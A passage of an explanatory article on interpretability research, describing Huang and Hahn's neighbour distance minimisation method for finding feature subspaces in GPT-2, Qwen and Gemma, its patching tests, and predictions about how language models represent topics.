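The separation depended on how often the groups were active together. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, they were active together only 6% of the time, and their directions began to overlap. The separation also depended on the number of dimensions. With four groups in ten dimensions, the two larger groups overlapped, because each of their features was rarer. With 16 dimensions, all the groups had room to separate, and some directions within them became perpendicular too.

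### Neighbour distance minimisation

In a real model, researchers don't know the features or their groups. Huang and Hahn therefore developed *neighbour distance minimisation*, which looks for the subspaces using only activations:

1. Rotate every activation with an orthogonal matrix R, and cut the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size. Each block is a candidate subspace.

2. For each activation and each block, find the other activation with the closest values in that block.

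3. Adjust R to make these distances as small as possible.

4. From time to time, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that score above a threshold, then continue training. Stop when no pair does.

The quantity that step 3 minimises is

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

where N is the number of activations, ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of rotated activation n in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block.

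Suppose four activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their two coordinates are independent properties. If each coordinate is a block, every value occurs twice, so all the distances to nearest neighbours are zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values in each block are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.71 in each block, or 1.41 in total. The method would therefore select the original axes, which keep the two properties apart.

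Small distances between neighbours mean that the values in a block are predictable, or have low entropy. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so when the method lowers the entropy of the blocks, it also makes them less dependent on one another. The connection between distance and entropy is loose, because entropy depends on the logarithms of the distances and the method uses the distances themselves.

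In the 12-dimensional network, the method started with six blocks of two dimensions and merged them into two blocks of six, which matched the two groups almost perfectly. It was less accurate with 160 or 400 features, where a few blocks still mixed groups.

### Testing the subspaces in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn then applied the method to GPT-2 Small, for which earlier researchers had worked out what information the model uses in certain tasks and where in the model it is. Four of the five tests came from the naming task that Makelov and colleagues also used. The fifth used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.

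In each test, they patched one subspace at a time and measured how much the answer changed. If a subspace corresponds to a variable the model uses, most of the effect should come from that subspace. In the year test, they patched in activations from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of the valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and patching any of the other 12 lowered it by no more than 5.4.

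They summarised each test with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and, with 11 subspaces, 0.91 when only one has any effect. A large subspace may have a large effect just because it contains a lot, so they also calculated the coefficient for the effect per dimension and per unit of variance. The table gives the averages.

| How the subspaces were chosen | Average concentration |
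|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest directions in the smallest blocks | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest directions in the smallest blocks | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The researchers chose the method's settings on these same tests, which could have inflated its score. But 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above 0.56, so the choice of settings explains little of the advantage. Results varied by test. The method scored about 0.9, close to the maximum, for the previous token. For the identity of the repeated name, its total effect had a concentration of only 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the autoencoder clusters. The score also fell to about 0.6 when the method was trained on activations from a different collection of web pages.

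None of the five tests involved topic. The evidence for a topic subspace comes from reading examples instead.

### What the subspaces seemed to contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn chose one activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, the matches in one subspace were mostly other instances of "a". The matches in another were words that followed "under", those in a third were tokens near position 118, and those in a fourth came from texts about licences and permission.

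They did this for every subspace in two layers:

| Apparent content | Dimensions in layer 4 | Dimensions in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The last few words | 512 (five subspaces) | 416 (five subspaces) |
| Previous token | 64 | – |
| Whether the current token is a repetition | 64 | – |
| What followed an earlier instance of the token | – | 64 |
| Topic or main object described | 32 | 64 |
| Grammatical role | – | 64 |
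| Position in the text | 32 | 32 |
| Unclear | 64 (two subspaces) | 128 (four subspaces) |

(The paper's list gives 32 dimensions for grammatical role in layer 9, but another of its tables gives 64, and only 64 makes the total 768.)

The topic subspace takes up only 4% of the dimensions in layer 4 and 8% in layer 9. In this subspace, tokens from the licence passage matched texts about software, while tokens from elsewhere matched technical descriptions of medical processes or online advertisements.

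However, these labels are the researchers' judgements from reading a sample of matches, and they did not measure how much information about the topic lies outside the subspace. There is probably a lot, because the subspaces for the last few words would reveal the topic whenever they held a word like "oven" or "defendant".

Some subspaces had no clear meaning. In one of them, nearly every activation pointed in the same direction. Activations in this subspace usually had a length of 10 to 50, but the length rose to about 2,000 at the end-of-text marker, which looks like a massive activation. In layer 8, a subspace with the same pattern had by far the largest effect in one of the naming tests, so a subspace can be important to the model even when readers find nothing in common among its examples.

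Other subspaces encoded different information in different contexts. The repetition subspace switched to encoding the current token when that token was common or had not appeared before. Huang and Hahn suggest that their method may have failed to separate two subspaces in this case. The method also started with blocks of 32 dimensions, so it could not have isolated a property such as grammatical number, which may need only one direction.

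### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the text

The method also found useful divisions in two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Huang and Hahn gave the models a false statement, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked them to complete the sentence again. A model can copy "Literature" from the text or use its stored knowledge and answer "Physics". Qwen copied about 60% of the time.

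The researchers disrupted each route separately. Replacing both instances of the name with an invented one leaves the model with no stored knowledge to use. Replacing only the first means the false statement is about somebody else, so the model has nothing relevant to copy.

Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen with activations from prompts where both names were invented made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace with activations from prompts where only the first name was invented did not change how often the model used stored knowledge. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Some of Gemma's subspaces were similarly selective, but subspaces from PCA or random rotations tended to affect both copying and the use of stored knowledge.

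This is good evidence that the two routes use partly separate subspaces, but it comes from one kind of question, at one layer per model, with the best of several settings tried. It also isn't clear what the subspaces carry, since one that affects stored knowledge might hold the person's identity rather than the fact about the prize.

Huang and Hahn hope researchers will eventually be able to follow whole computations from subspace to subspace. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a similar goal, a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

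### One subspace for all topics

Most passages are about one subject at a time, so topics rarely occur together. If language models arrange features as the 40-feature network did, all topics should share one subspace, with no separate block of dimensions for cooking or law, and an activation's position in that subspace should indicate the topic.

The GPT-2 results fit this prediction, since each of the two layers had one apparent topic subspace that covered many subjects. The merging rule could have produced this result artificially. If cooking and law were the only topics and had separate blocks, one block would be active exactly when the other was not, so the two would have high mutual information and the method would merge them. The topic subspace in layer 4 can't have come from merging, though, because it has 32 dimensions, the size at which every block started. Web text also covers far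 more than 32 subjects, so each subject can't have its own dimension there.

If topics share a subspace, looking for dimensions that vary in recipes but not in contracts would find little, because both would vary within it. This would explain the lack of topic-specific dimensions in tailcalled's test of Llama-3-8B, but so could the weaknesses of that test. A better method would be to calculate the average activation for each of many topics and fit a subspace to the differences, as researchers have done for languages. Researchers could look in the slow subspace too, though activations there also vary with formatting.

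The number of topics in such a study would matter because the averages for k topics, like those for languages, can reveal at most k − 1 dimensions. Under the factored account, the subspace should need all k − 1, since tracking the probabilities of k topics takes k − 1 numbers. The 40-feature network, by contrast, used only five dimensions for 20 features. Researchers could therefore add topics and check whether the number of dimensions keeps rising by one with each added topic or levels off.

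Details that occur in only one topic could also share dimensions. A recipe may give an oven temperature and a court report a prison term, but few texts give both. Suppose one coordinate, t, is 1 for cooking and −1 for law, and another, v, holds the oven temperature in recipes and the prison term in court reports, on a scale from 0 to 10. A feed-forward layer could read the oven temperature as

ReLU(v + 10t − 10)

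This equals v in a recipe and 0 in a court report. By the argument of Saurez and colleagues, the output layer can't do this, because it gives v the same weight in every text. So this kind of sharing is possible only for information that non-linear parts of the model read. Nobody seems to have looked for it in a language model.

Texts that mix topics, such as a food-safety regulation or a court report about a football match, would be the best test of the whole account. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for cooking and (0, 1) for law. If the model represents topic as one property with a single value, tokens in a food-safety regulation should fall near (0.5, 0.5) or switch between the two averages. If it stores the topics independently, they should fall near (1, 1). Researchers would need to examine tokens individually, because averaging a text that switches would also give (0.5, 0.5).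 The word-list experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests switching, because the first colour word displaced most of the animals.

The account also predicts that topics that often appear together, such as law and business, have directions closer to perpendicular than equally similar topics that rarely appear together. The comparison has to control for similarity because topics with similar vocabulary may have similar directions anyway.

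If the model packs topics closely, texts that mix topics should also cause errors. In the earlier example of five features in a plane, two features active together made the inactive one between them register more strongly than either. A text about two topics might likewise register as a third that it never mentions. Researchers could train topic probes on single-topic texts, run them on mixed texts, and check whether the false readings fall on topics whose directions lie between those of the two topics present.
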